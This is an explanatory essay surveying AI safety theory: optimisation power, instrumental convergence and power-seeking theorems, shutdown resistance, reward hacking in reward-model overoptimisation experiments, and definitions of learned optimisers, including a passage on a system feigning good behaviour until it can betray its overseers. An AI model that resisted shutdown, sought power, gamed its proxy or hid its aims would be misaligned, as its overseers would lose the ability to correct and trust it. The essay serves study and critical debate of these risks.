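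The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and aims. Yudkowsky added that we should take this stance only when no better description leaves out the goal. There is no point in saying that a coin "wants" to land heads if we can simply say that it always does. Similarly, we can simply say that the dial that has rusted in place is stuck. Describing the dial on the shopkeeper's lock as stuck at one code, however, would have been wrong by the second morning. A description in terms of goals is generally useful when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its steps and still predict where it will end up. For example, somebody playing against Deep Blue could be fairly sure of losing without being able to predict a single move.

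Hanson remarked that his objection did not seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky thought this was because most of the things we usefully call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than the time between our observations. People are a harder case. *Optimization* rules out any process that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no ranking fits it. A commenter, Lara Foster, thought that people often choose in this way. Another commenter pointed out that a prisoner offered food, water or a good book every few hours will not pick the same thing each time, and is right not to. Choices that seem circular may no longer seem so once the observer takes into account how hungry the prisoner is.

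The condition that no simpler description exists also excludes the thermostat, but only for some observers. An engineer who knows how the thermostat works can predict it from its parts, while a visitor who has never seen one may do better by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Yudkowsky accepted this consequence, writing that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to treat people as having goals, because it could predict their brains as we predict the moving parts of a machine. But a burglar is no less of a threat when somebody can predict him this way, so the test is a poor guide to which systems are dangerous, even though it is a good guide to when it is useful to talk about goals.

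### "Necessary and sufficient"

The measure allows a closer test of Yudkowsky's claim that the notion of a powerful optimisation process is necessary and sufficient for discussing AI with global effects. In support of the claim, he wrote that people may call an AI mechanical and therefore "not really intelligent", but "you are still dead" if it produces a series of actions that wipes out humanity.

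Yudkowsky's argument works against anyone who thinks a machine is safe because it isn't called intelligent, since a system does the same things whatever people call it. But someone who denies that a machine is really intelligent may be predicting that no machine could find such a series of actions. Yudkowsky assumes a machine that has already found one, so his argument gives no reason to reject that prediction.

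The claim would be false if it meant that a high score is enough for a large effect on the world, because the program that prints 10 million zeros affects nobody. Armstrong pointed out that the score reflects how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. He wrote that an AI whose solution scores 10,000 bits more than the human one but is only slightly better "is not one to fear". Suppose that solutions range in value from 0 to 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. A commenter defended the measure by saying that such a problem leaves little room for improvement. That is true, but how much harm an optimiser can do depends on how much room there is, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

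A ranking of outcomes also doesn't show whether a certainty of the second best is preferable to an even chance of the best or the worst. Where chance is involved, *Optimization* therefore recommends that the observer use a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical value, and count the plans whose average value would be at least as high as that of the chosen plan. This works only if the observer's probabilities are good. If the other mind is better informed, the observer will underestimate its plans and therefore its power. The main warning sign is that its plans keep turning out better than the observer expected.

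A low score does not rule out a large effect either. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch whose setting decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and choosing that setting takes one bit. An AI that starts with only an internet connection may need a great many more bits to reach the switch, but an AI that people have already connected to it needs only the one. The optimisation power needed for a catastrophe therefore depends on how much access the AI's owners have given it.

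Yudkowsky refers to the notion of an optimisation process, including its preference ordering, and not to a high bit count. On this reading, he claims that we can discuss what an AI might do to the world by asking where it is steering and how well, without deciding whether it is "really" intelligent. This is reasonable as long as the discussion also covers what is at stake and what the AI has access to.

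A measure of optimisation power should also account for opposition. Armstrong remarked that a simple program like the one in Legg's objection has immense optimisation power when left alone, but close to none when competent agents are trying to derail it. A commenter suggested putting several optimisers in a room and seeing whose goal the room ends up serving. This is a better test of danger than the lock, which just stays shut until someone enters the right code. People who discover that an AI is doing damage will change the code, cut the power or call the police, and the AI is dangerous to the extent that it can still reach its target when they do.

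## From finding means to doing harm, 2008 to 2026

An AI that can overcome human opposition is dangerous only if it has some reason to do what people oppose. Writers on AI safety have suggested two reasons. First, gathering resources and keeping itself running may help a machine achieve almost any objective, but could bring it into conflict with people. Second, people usually have to give a machine a proxy for what they want, and a strong optimiser may satisfy the proxy in ways they would hate.

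### Useful for almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. The word "drives" refers to tendencies that follow from pursuing a goal, so the argument doesn't assume that machines have instincts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental subgoals because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.

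Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an AI that only wants to prove theorems. Money would help it, because it could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Staying switched on would help too, and so would keeping its goal, since an AI reprogrammed to write poetry would prove fewer theorems.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses "optimization power" to mean the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether that effort comes from its builders or from the system itself. Dividing this effort by the difficulty of improving the system gives the speed at which it improves. In this debate, the phrase instead describes how well a system steers outcomes.

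Instrumental subgoals are not useful for every goal. Money, for example, is no use to an agent whose goal is to do nothing. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself if it could not control the goals of its improved successor. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has examined the proposed subgoals one by one and found a good case for only some of them, such as keeping options open. Eric Drexler, who studies future technologies, argues that people could build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. Bales and colleagues also discuss the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have. Those goals may not be typical of all possible goals, so a subgoal that is useful for most goals could be useless to those systems.

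### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to replace these intuitions with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent's actions move it between a finite number of states. A reward function R gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

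The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward an optimal policy would collect from s onwards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control where it starts, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

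Suppose a warehouse robot in the loading bay can either stay there or move to the aisle for good, while a robot that is off can only stay off. Each of the three states (bay, aisle and off) has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The robot that is off collects the same reward for ever, and that reward averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. The robot in the bay can spend every later step in whichever of its two places has the higher reward. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. If it could choose among ten places, its POWER would be 10/11.

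These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn. If all the reward went to the off state, that state would have the most POWER. To deal with this, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. If the three rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, there are six ways to assign them. The off state gets 0.9 in two of the six, and in the other four a robot that maximises its long-run average reward will stay on. With a thousand places to end up, the off state would get the highest reward in only one arrangement in a thousand. The theorem covers much more complicated environments, provided that one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another. Most ways of shuffling the rewards then favour the larger set. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

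Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would "generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem does not prove this, and an agent can seek POWER without taking anything from others, as the robot that stays in the loading bay does. The theorem applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, but the policies that machines learn for complicated tasks are rarely optimal.

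### Thorstad's reply

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) distinguishes between power being useful to an agent, the agent pursuing it, and the agent pursuing it to an extreme degree. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, for example, but he doesn't pursue it whenever he can, since he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Even people who do pursue money rarely seek permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would pursue power to that degree, and Thorstad finds that the theorems do not show this.

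He also objects to counting reward functions as if nobody chose them. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of these acts would rank something other than helping highest, but this is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her. The designers of an AI will likewise try to choose a good reward function, so the claim that they are likely to fail needs a separate argument.

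Thorstad's best example replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can wander through but never leave. The only activity there is internal and harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, so offering AIs Dreamland would be an easy way to make them harmless. Someone could reply that an agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next, but they would then have given up counting states, and could no longer use the count to show that agents avoid shutdown. The combination lock raised the same problem for the measure in bits, because the score depended on how somebody had divided up the outcomes.

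The theorem is therefore weak evidence about machines that people will build. A simpler argument, which does not depend on counting states, gives reason to expect some resistance to shutdown. Designers usually reward machines for work done. A robot that earns a point for each parcel it loads earns nothing while it is off, so its reward favours staying on unless the designers offset this. The incentive might still be slight, and Thorstad's question about how far the robot would go remains open.

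A 2015 model by Nate Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen deals directly with resources. Thorstad describes its simplest case, in which an agent can destroy a useful bit in one region of the universe and use the energy to create one in another. Suppose people live in a region where the agent values each bit at 1, and it values bits elsewhere at 3. The agent gains 2 for every bit it moves, so it strips the human region even though it values that region somewhat. Thorstad answers that the designers could simply give the human region the highest value, and the agent would then move resources towards people. This is right within the model, but whether designers could do it in practice depends on how well they can specify what people value, which is the problem with proxies.

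### Power from position

POWER is defined for agents that are already as skilful as possible, so differences in POWER come only from an agent's position and what it can reach from there. A genius in a locked cell has little POWER. This fits Robin Hanson and Dwarkesh Patel's objection to equating intelligence with power, which is that power comes more from institutions and resources than from cognition.

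*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) incorporates the objection into its account of the risk. A model produces recommendations or actions, but institutions decide how much authority to give them, and infrastructure carries them out. For example, a bank's model may recommend refusing a loan, but the applicant goes without the money only if the bank acts on the recommendation.

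Extra resources are not always worth acquiring either. If acquiring them took no time and carried no risk, they could never reduce the best result an agent can achieve, because it could leave them unused. But acquiring them takes time, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, and may provoke a response. An AI that expected the army to arrive if it seized a power station might serve its goal better by leaving the station alone. Instrumental subgoals therefore lead to open conflict only if the agent expects, rightly or wrongly, to win.

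Bales and colleagues describe three ways an AI could nevertheless acquire power. It might be skilled enough to make money on the stock market or develop new weapons. Many copies of it might cooperate, since software is easy to copy. Or people might hand power over because the AI is useful, as when an army gives it control of drones. The handover needs the least skill of the three, and the power would come from institutions. The objection is therefore a good reason to watch what people let AIs control, but it doesn't show that AIs would remain powerless.

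### What an objective leaves out

Stuart Russell argues that the danger comes from an AI system making competent decisions, whether or not it is conscious or wants power. He expects a system to push variables to extreme values when its objective leaves them out.

Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of nurses' time to divide between treating patients and talking to their families, and it asks an AI to maximise the number of patients treated. Every hour moved from conversation to treatment raises the score. A weak optimiser that tries a few rotas may leave some time for families, but a perfect one will leave none. If talking to families took no time away from treatment, cutting it would not raise the score. Russell's prediction therefore holds best where the neglected variable competes with the measured ones for a scarce resource.

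The computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in 2020. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recounts that they found conditions under which leaving a single attribute out of the objective always ends in catastrophe. Whether an actual omission does serious harm depends on what the designers forgot and how much the system controls. The omission in the hospital might distress families, but it would not end civilisation.

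### The best of a thousand answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised for a proxy before its answers get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true measure of an answer's quality. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

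The researchers then raised a language model's proxy score, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, a simpler method in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new answers and the original model's. This is the average of log (π/ρ), where π is the probability of an answer after optimisation and ρ its probability before. The same ratio appeared in the penalty that kept GPT-2 writing fluent English.

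For best-of-n, the divergence has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation starts by ranking all possible answers on a scale u from 0, the worst by the proxy's score, to 1, the best. The original model's answers are equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. For the best of n answers to fall at u, the other n − 1 must fall below u, so choosing the best of n makes an answer at u n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was under the original model. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n answers, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

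Choosing the better of two answers comes to only 0.19 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With 1,000 answers, log n is 6.91, and subtracting the fraction, which is almost 1, leaves about 5.9 nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 8.5 bits. A method that guaranteed an answer from the top thousandth would need about 10 bits, the same as that answer's score on Yudkowsky's measure. Best-of-1,000 needs less because its best answer sometimes falls outside the top thousandth.

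As the language model moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept climbing, but the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly it later does harm. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and by 25 nats the whole gain would be lost. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

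Gao and colleagues think the gold reward fell mainly because the language model had moved beyond the kinds of answers on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot alone explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, half of each gain in the proxy score would be real, and the gold reward would never go down.

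Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. When the researchers replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was about the same. This is evidence against the idea that more capable systems exploit a proxy more, but the researchers tried only these two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

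The KL divergence is also an unreliable measure of optimisation power. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods. A model that learned to begin every answer with a different greeting would diverge from its starting point without getting better at its task, while a small, well-aimed change could greatly alter its behaviour.

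### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall does not depend on a separate reward model. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports similar declines with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a reward model first.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of extra comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model, in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

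gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the logarithm is about 8.7. Optimising beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons don't hold enough information about which answers are good. Doubling that threshold to 17.4 nats would take about 1.8 billion comparisons. People can therefore safely optimise harder if they collect more comparisons, but the number they need grows exponentially with the amount of optimisation.

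Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. However, their theory describes wasted effort better than danger, because in their model an answer that nobody has compared is, on average, as good as any other. An optimiser that selects for the proxy's mistakes therefore ends up with ordinary answers, never disastrous ones.

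Sometimes the true reward doesn't rise even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features, including citations and legal jargon. The proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations, while the true reward stayed close to zero. The model pushed these features as far as the limit on answer length allowed. This is the kind of extreme Russell predicted, but the result was useless legal writing, and no model in these experiments had the means to do anything worse.

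### One wrong value

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by researchers at Dovetail Research and the University of São Paulo, extends the argument to optimisers of unlimited power. It combines the researchers' definition of an optimiser, in which a number k represents its power, with an idealised safety test. The test guarantees that the agent's values match people's in all but a small share β of possible states of the world. A set of values is catastrophic if it would lead any optimiser to the worst possible state as k grows without limit.

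Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach and an AI controls two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, at 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them has to turn, and at 0 if both turn, because they then crash. The AI agrees about everything except the crash, which it values at 1. In one of the optimisers that the paper describes, the probability of a state x is proportional to

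p(x) × exp(k × g(x))

where p(x) is its starting probability and g(x) its value to the AI. Suppose the crash starts with a probability of one in a thousand, and the other three outcomes share the rest equally. The formula then gives these results:

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01 |

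The result rises and then falls, as in the language model experiments. At moderate power, the AI mostly avoids unnecessary turns, which people also want, so a test at k = 20 would show a definite improvement. Its one mistaken value decides the outcome only at high power.

According to the paper's theorem for finite worlds, if people regard no state as perfect, catastrophic values can pass the test if it allows any errors. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so an AI that was wrong about only one of them would agree with people on over 99.9999% of them. If people regard many states as perfect, the test can safely allow more errors, because an AI with catastrophic values would have to be wrong about all of those states as well as the worst one.

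A second theorem shows that no test of this kind is strict enough in worlds that vary continuously. The proof adds a spike to the human values at the worst state, thin enough for the test to miss. The paper also extends Russell's argument to agents whose objectives include everything humans care about. An AI running a restaurant may care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but weigh them differently. It could then serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

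These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass a test, but not how often training would produce them. The spike in the proof is artificial, and the researchers expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. "Catastrophic" is also relative to the states in the model. If the worst that could happen at the junction were a ten-minute delay, an AI that always caused the delay would count as catastrophic.

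The paper recommends limiting optimisation as well as testing values. It mentions quantilisers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of options. At the junction, a quantiliser that drew from the top 10% would cause a crash 1% of the time and achieve an average value of 0.89. It can multiply the starting probability of any outcome by at most ten, however highly it rates that outcome. This limit protects people only if disasters have a low starting probability.

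### Competence without malice

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical form to the argument that harm does not require malice. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent whose objective judges it only by outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The paper describes the risk as "due to extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over. But a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an equally random network would rearrange the world to increase that output, and people would probably not survive.

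Marklund and colleagues also imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores well by reducing outages and passing tests. They argue that if it acted at random, it would struggle to produce even one change that the engineers accepted. This is reassuring only because the engineers check the changes. If the agent controlled the main circuit breakers directly, random actions could do great harm, as with Lanier's drones. Under the conditions of the paper's proof, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results, as stopping in time did in the experiments with language models.

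Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious. They agree that harm requires neither hatred nor consciousness, but argue that an incentive in an idealised model is not evidence that a trained system will act on it. They say that anyone who predicts an AI will resist shutdown must also show that it has learned to resist and has the means to do so.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale for distinguishing catastrophes from lesser harms caused by a machine's actions. The top of the scale is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the bottom is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want, as if all the benefits of past human effort had disappeared. If these are 100 and 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might leave the world at 99.999, which is harmful but nowhere near catastrophic. A malicious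 agent could push the value below 0 by aiming at what people hate most. An indifferent one would do less damage, just as people who clear a rainforest for timber harm its animals less than if they set out to torture them.

The scale measures the outcome regardless of its cause, so a faulty early-warning system that started a nuclear war could bring the world almost as close to 0 as an optimiser with the wrong objective.

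## What counts as an optimiser, 2018 to 2020

Telling a faulty warning system from an optimiser with the wrong objective requires some idea of what an optimiser is. In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan used two harmless examples, a bottle cap and his own liver, to show how hard it is to define one.

Filan worried that programmers might create a learned optimiser without noticing. Reinforcement learning might produce a neural network that chooses its actions by searching for those that score well on a measure of its own. If that measure and the reward favour different actions once the programmers deploy the network, it could steer the world towards an outcome nobody wanted.

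Filan therefore wanted a definition that people could check against a program's source code before running it. The intentional stance doesn't provide one, because it is most useful when nobody can predict a system from its parts. Anyone with the source code can work out step by step what the program will do, but that doesn't make the program any less of an optimiser.

### A bottle cap and a liver

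Filan criticised the definition that a system optimises an objective to the extent that the objective ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random instead. He thought Yudkowsky's definition was of this type. This type of definition works well for a chess engine, which would stop winning if it moved at random.

Under this definition, a bottle cap would count as an optimiser of the amount of water in the bottle. Water stays in a closed bottle, but evaporates from an open one or spills when somebody knocks it over. Filan thought it was wrong to count the cap as an optimiser, because it is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

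Filan admitted that Yudkowsky had an answer. Yudkowsky attributes goals only when no simpler description will do, and it is simpler to describe a bottle cap as a rigid object of a certain shape than to give it a goal. This answer made Filan uncomfortable, because a poor optimiser may make complicated mistakes that are easy to predict from its source code, and it should surely still count as an optimiser.

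He chose the liver as a second example because it has no such simple description. If his liver stopped working, he would soon be unable to earn money. Given how the rest of his body works, hardly anything else the liver could do would make him much richer. Under the definition, the liver is therefore an excellent optimiser of his bank balance, but it seems far more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins and makes proteins.

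Readers suggested repairs to the definition. One proposed that such things are products of an optimiser, so the definition picks out whatever is downstream of one. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer hotels without it.

Another reader argued that optimisers exist only in the mind of the observer. Bubbles in a pan of boiling water appear, grow, split and die, much as bacteria do, but because we know how bubbles work, we don't think of them as pursuing anything. Filan disagreed, saying that even if he understood every step of a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, it would still seem to him to be optimising.

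A better suggestion came from a reader who imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, with its own manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. On an ordinary day it would do what a plastic cap does. But a person with pliers could remove the plastic cap and might never manage to remove the superintelligent one. On this view, an optimiser is a system that gets its result in a wide range of circumstances, including hostile ones.

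### Any behaviour maximises something

Filan's two examples have objectives that most people would recognise, such as keeping water in a bottle. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, pointed out in 2018 that anyone can invent an objective to fit any behaviour at all. Take a robot that follows some rule for choosing its next action a, given its history h, which is everything that has happened to it so far. Then define a utility function:

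U(h, a) = 1 if the rule would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise

A function can be written that gives a robot a score of 1 at every step for whatever it does, and less for any other behaviour. This is possible even for a robot that only twitches because its motors are wired to a random number generator. Shah remarked that a robot that breaks down can also be described as maximising a function, one that gives full marks for breaking down at exactly that moment.

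Yudkowsky answered earlier versions of this point by saying that assuming a goal should shorten the description of events. Shah's function fails that test, because writing it out takes as long as listing everything the robot would do. But Shah offered it as a reply to coherence arguments, not as a useful description.

Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap her apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, leaving her with the fruit she started with and threepence less. According to coherence arguments, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way must act as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. But the twitching robot also maximises a utility function, the one Shah gives, and nobody would say that it has a goal. Coherence arguments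 therefore don't show that any very intelligent AI will pursue goals.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* likewise argues that there is pressure towards goals, but no guarantee of them. A critic of Shah argued that this pressure comes from training. If training grades an AI on later outcomes, it will penalise strategies that go round in circles and weed out an AI that merely twitches. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to pursue outcomes, but it depends on how people train AI. It therefore supports Shah's point that the mathematics alone doesn't show that intelligent machines will have goals.

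The twitching robot also shows how a harmless system differs from a dangerous one. A superintelligent AI that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have the usual instrumental subgoals, such as staying switched on. Shah agreed that this AI would be a threat, while motors wired to random numbers would not. The two systems might make the same movements for years, and their behaviour would differ only when something interfered with the twitching.

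### Searching through options

The year after Filan's essay, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined an optimiser by its internal workings rather than its effects on the world. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents.

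By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it doesn't search through anything. The optimiser was the person who considered various ways to close a bottle and picked one. Hubinger and colleagues say that, by the same reasoning, a network trained to label photographs is generally not an optimiser, although the algorithm that trained it is. They count people as optimisers but not plants, which follow habits that evolution selected.

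The definition also excludes Shah's function. A brick maximises the objective of behaving like a brick, but Hubinger and colleagues call this a "behavioral objective", which an observer infers from a system's behaviour. It need not correspond to anything the system uses to choose what to do.

Filan raised several objections with Evan Hubinger in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts. One was that it might be easier to define optimisers by their behaviour, since training selects networks for their behaviour. Hubinger replied by describing an AI that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. Training could produce a network that heads for exits or one that heads for green arrows, and the two would behave the same in training. If the arrow were then placed in the middle of a larger maze, one would go to the exit and the other to the arrow. Hubinger argued that to predict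 which network training will produce, researchers need to know what is going on inside the network and which internal arrangements training favours.

This is a good argument for studying the internals, but it doesn't show that search is the right thing to look for. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say their real concern is systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

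There are good reasons to doubt that explicit search is necessary. In one experiment, a small network learned to go to the nearest key in a simple game world, which was not what its designers wanted, even though it was too simple to do explicit search. Hubinger himself guessed on AXRP that OpenAI Five, a set of AI agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was mostly a collection of habits without a clear internal objective. It would still have made sense for an opponent to assume that it was trying to win.

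The requirement that the system represent its objective causes further trouble. One commenter gave the example of a line of code that replaces a number y with

y × (1.5 − x × y² / 2)

If x is 4 and y starts at 0.4, repeating this line gives 0.472, then 0.498, then 0.49998, and the result settles at 0.5, which is 1 divided by the square root of 4. The program is solving an optimisation problem by a standard method, but the objective appears nowhere in it. A brain may be similar, since presumably no part of it encodes a single function for the rest to maximise. If so, the strict wording would exclude people, whom Hubinger and his co-authors wanted to include.

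Even an objective that is written down can mislead. Filan imagined a bad programmer who writes a program to get through a maze quickly, defining "my_utility" as the length of the path and "my_maximizer" as a function that finds the minimum. Someone who read only the names would conclude that the program sought the longest path, when it finds the shortest. Hubinger agreed that the true objective is the opposite of the one labelled as utility, and said that reading a trained network would require tools good enough to avoid such mistakes.

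In 2021 nobody had such tools. When asked how often trained networks were optimisers in his sense, Hubinger said he had no idea, though he guessed that most were not. The definition had the form Filan wanted, since it concerned the workings of a program, but nobody could apply it to the programs he was worried about. Researchers have since been able to study directly whether language models search internally. Looking back on his essay, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the kind of definition he had asked for.

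### Trying many options or taking one path

Abram Demski, who had suggested the bottle cap example to Filan in conversation, thought the search definition left out half the subject. He argues in *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) that people use the word "optimiser" for two different things.

A selection process can try out its options. A program that designs a bridge, for example, can generate a design, calculate how much weight it would bear, and try another. A bad design wastes only time, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which must adjust its course in flight using its sensor readings. It cannot fly ten different paths and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects where it can go next.

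The distinction partly explains why optimisation power is hard to measure in bits. The bridge program has an explicit list of options, so anyone can compare its final design with one chosen at random. The missile flies only one path, so anyone measuring its optimisation power has to decide which other paths it might have flown and what an unguided missile would have done.

Demski places several systems on a scale. A bottle cap has no sensors and almost no moving parts, so it barely controls anything. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Plants are like very complicated thermostats, since they pursue complicated ends in complicated surroundings with no obvious internal statement of the target. A guided missile may add a simple model of where its target is going, but it can calculate its course from a formula. A chess engine is a control process because it plays each game only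 once, but it chooses each move by selection, examining many possible moves on an imaginary board.

Engineers often build strong controllers with a search inside, and the search and the controller can perform differently. A game-playing engine's quality as a selector depends on the moves it finds on its imaginary board, while its quality as a controller depends on its results in real games. If its imaginary board had the rules wrong, the engine might search very well and still lose every game. A system can therefore meet the internal-search definition without successfully steering anything outside itself.

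A reader with experience of control engineering objected that Demski had made control sound like a poor substitute for search. Nobody needs to try out different heating patterns to warm a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit, because the best plan is to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough. On this view, people search only when they haven't worked out what to do. Demski replied that search also needs a good model, and does best in a game like chess, where the rules are known exactly and nothing is hidden.

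The exchange suggests that a very capable machine might do little searching. An AI that had already worked out how to achieve its goal could act on a formula, as the missile does, and be just as dangerous. Demski also argues that a system that searches through plans is more likely to work out that it should behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. A system that doesn't search in this way might still push powerfully towards the wrong result, but it wouldn't plan a betrayal.

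Demski doesn't claim to have a precise distinction between selection and control. He finds that selection doesn't always involve perfect feedback on each option, because ordinary search algorithms often lack it. Judging only the final result doesn't seem to set selection apart either, because evolution is a selection process in his sense and seems to have no final result. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and admits he is still somewhat confused.

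One of the researchers behind the search definition largely agreed with him. The team had focused on search partly because a system that searches should keep looking for high scores even in unfamiliar conditions, whereas a controller might stop working. The researcher had little confidence in this argument. He added that a definition based on behaviour would be better, because behaviour does the damage, but the team had not managed to find one.

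### Recovering from a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system by its behaviour. The definition applies to a whole physical system, including both the part that steers and the part it steers. The system is optimising if it tends to move from any of a large set of starting arrangements, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target arrangements, even if something disturbs it on the way.

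His first example is a computer program that finds the square root of 2. It looks for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with a guess, calculates the slope of this function, which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves the guess a little way downhill:

new guess = x − step size × 4x(x² − 2)

With a step size of 0.05 and a first guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The following guesses are 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, and they soon settle at 1.414.

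Suppose that someone changes the guess from 1.393 to 2 while the program is running. The slope there is 16, so the next guess is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the program recovers, continuing through 1.334 and 1.393. Flint points out that this is unusual. Most programs crash or give the wrong answer if someone overwrites a number while they are running.

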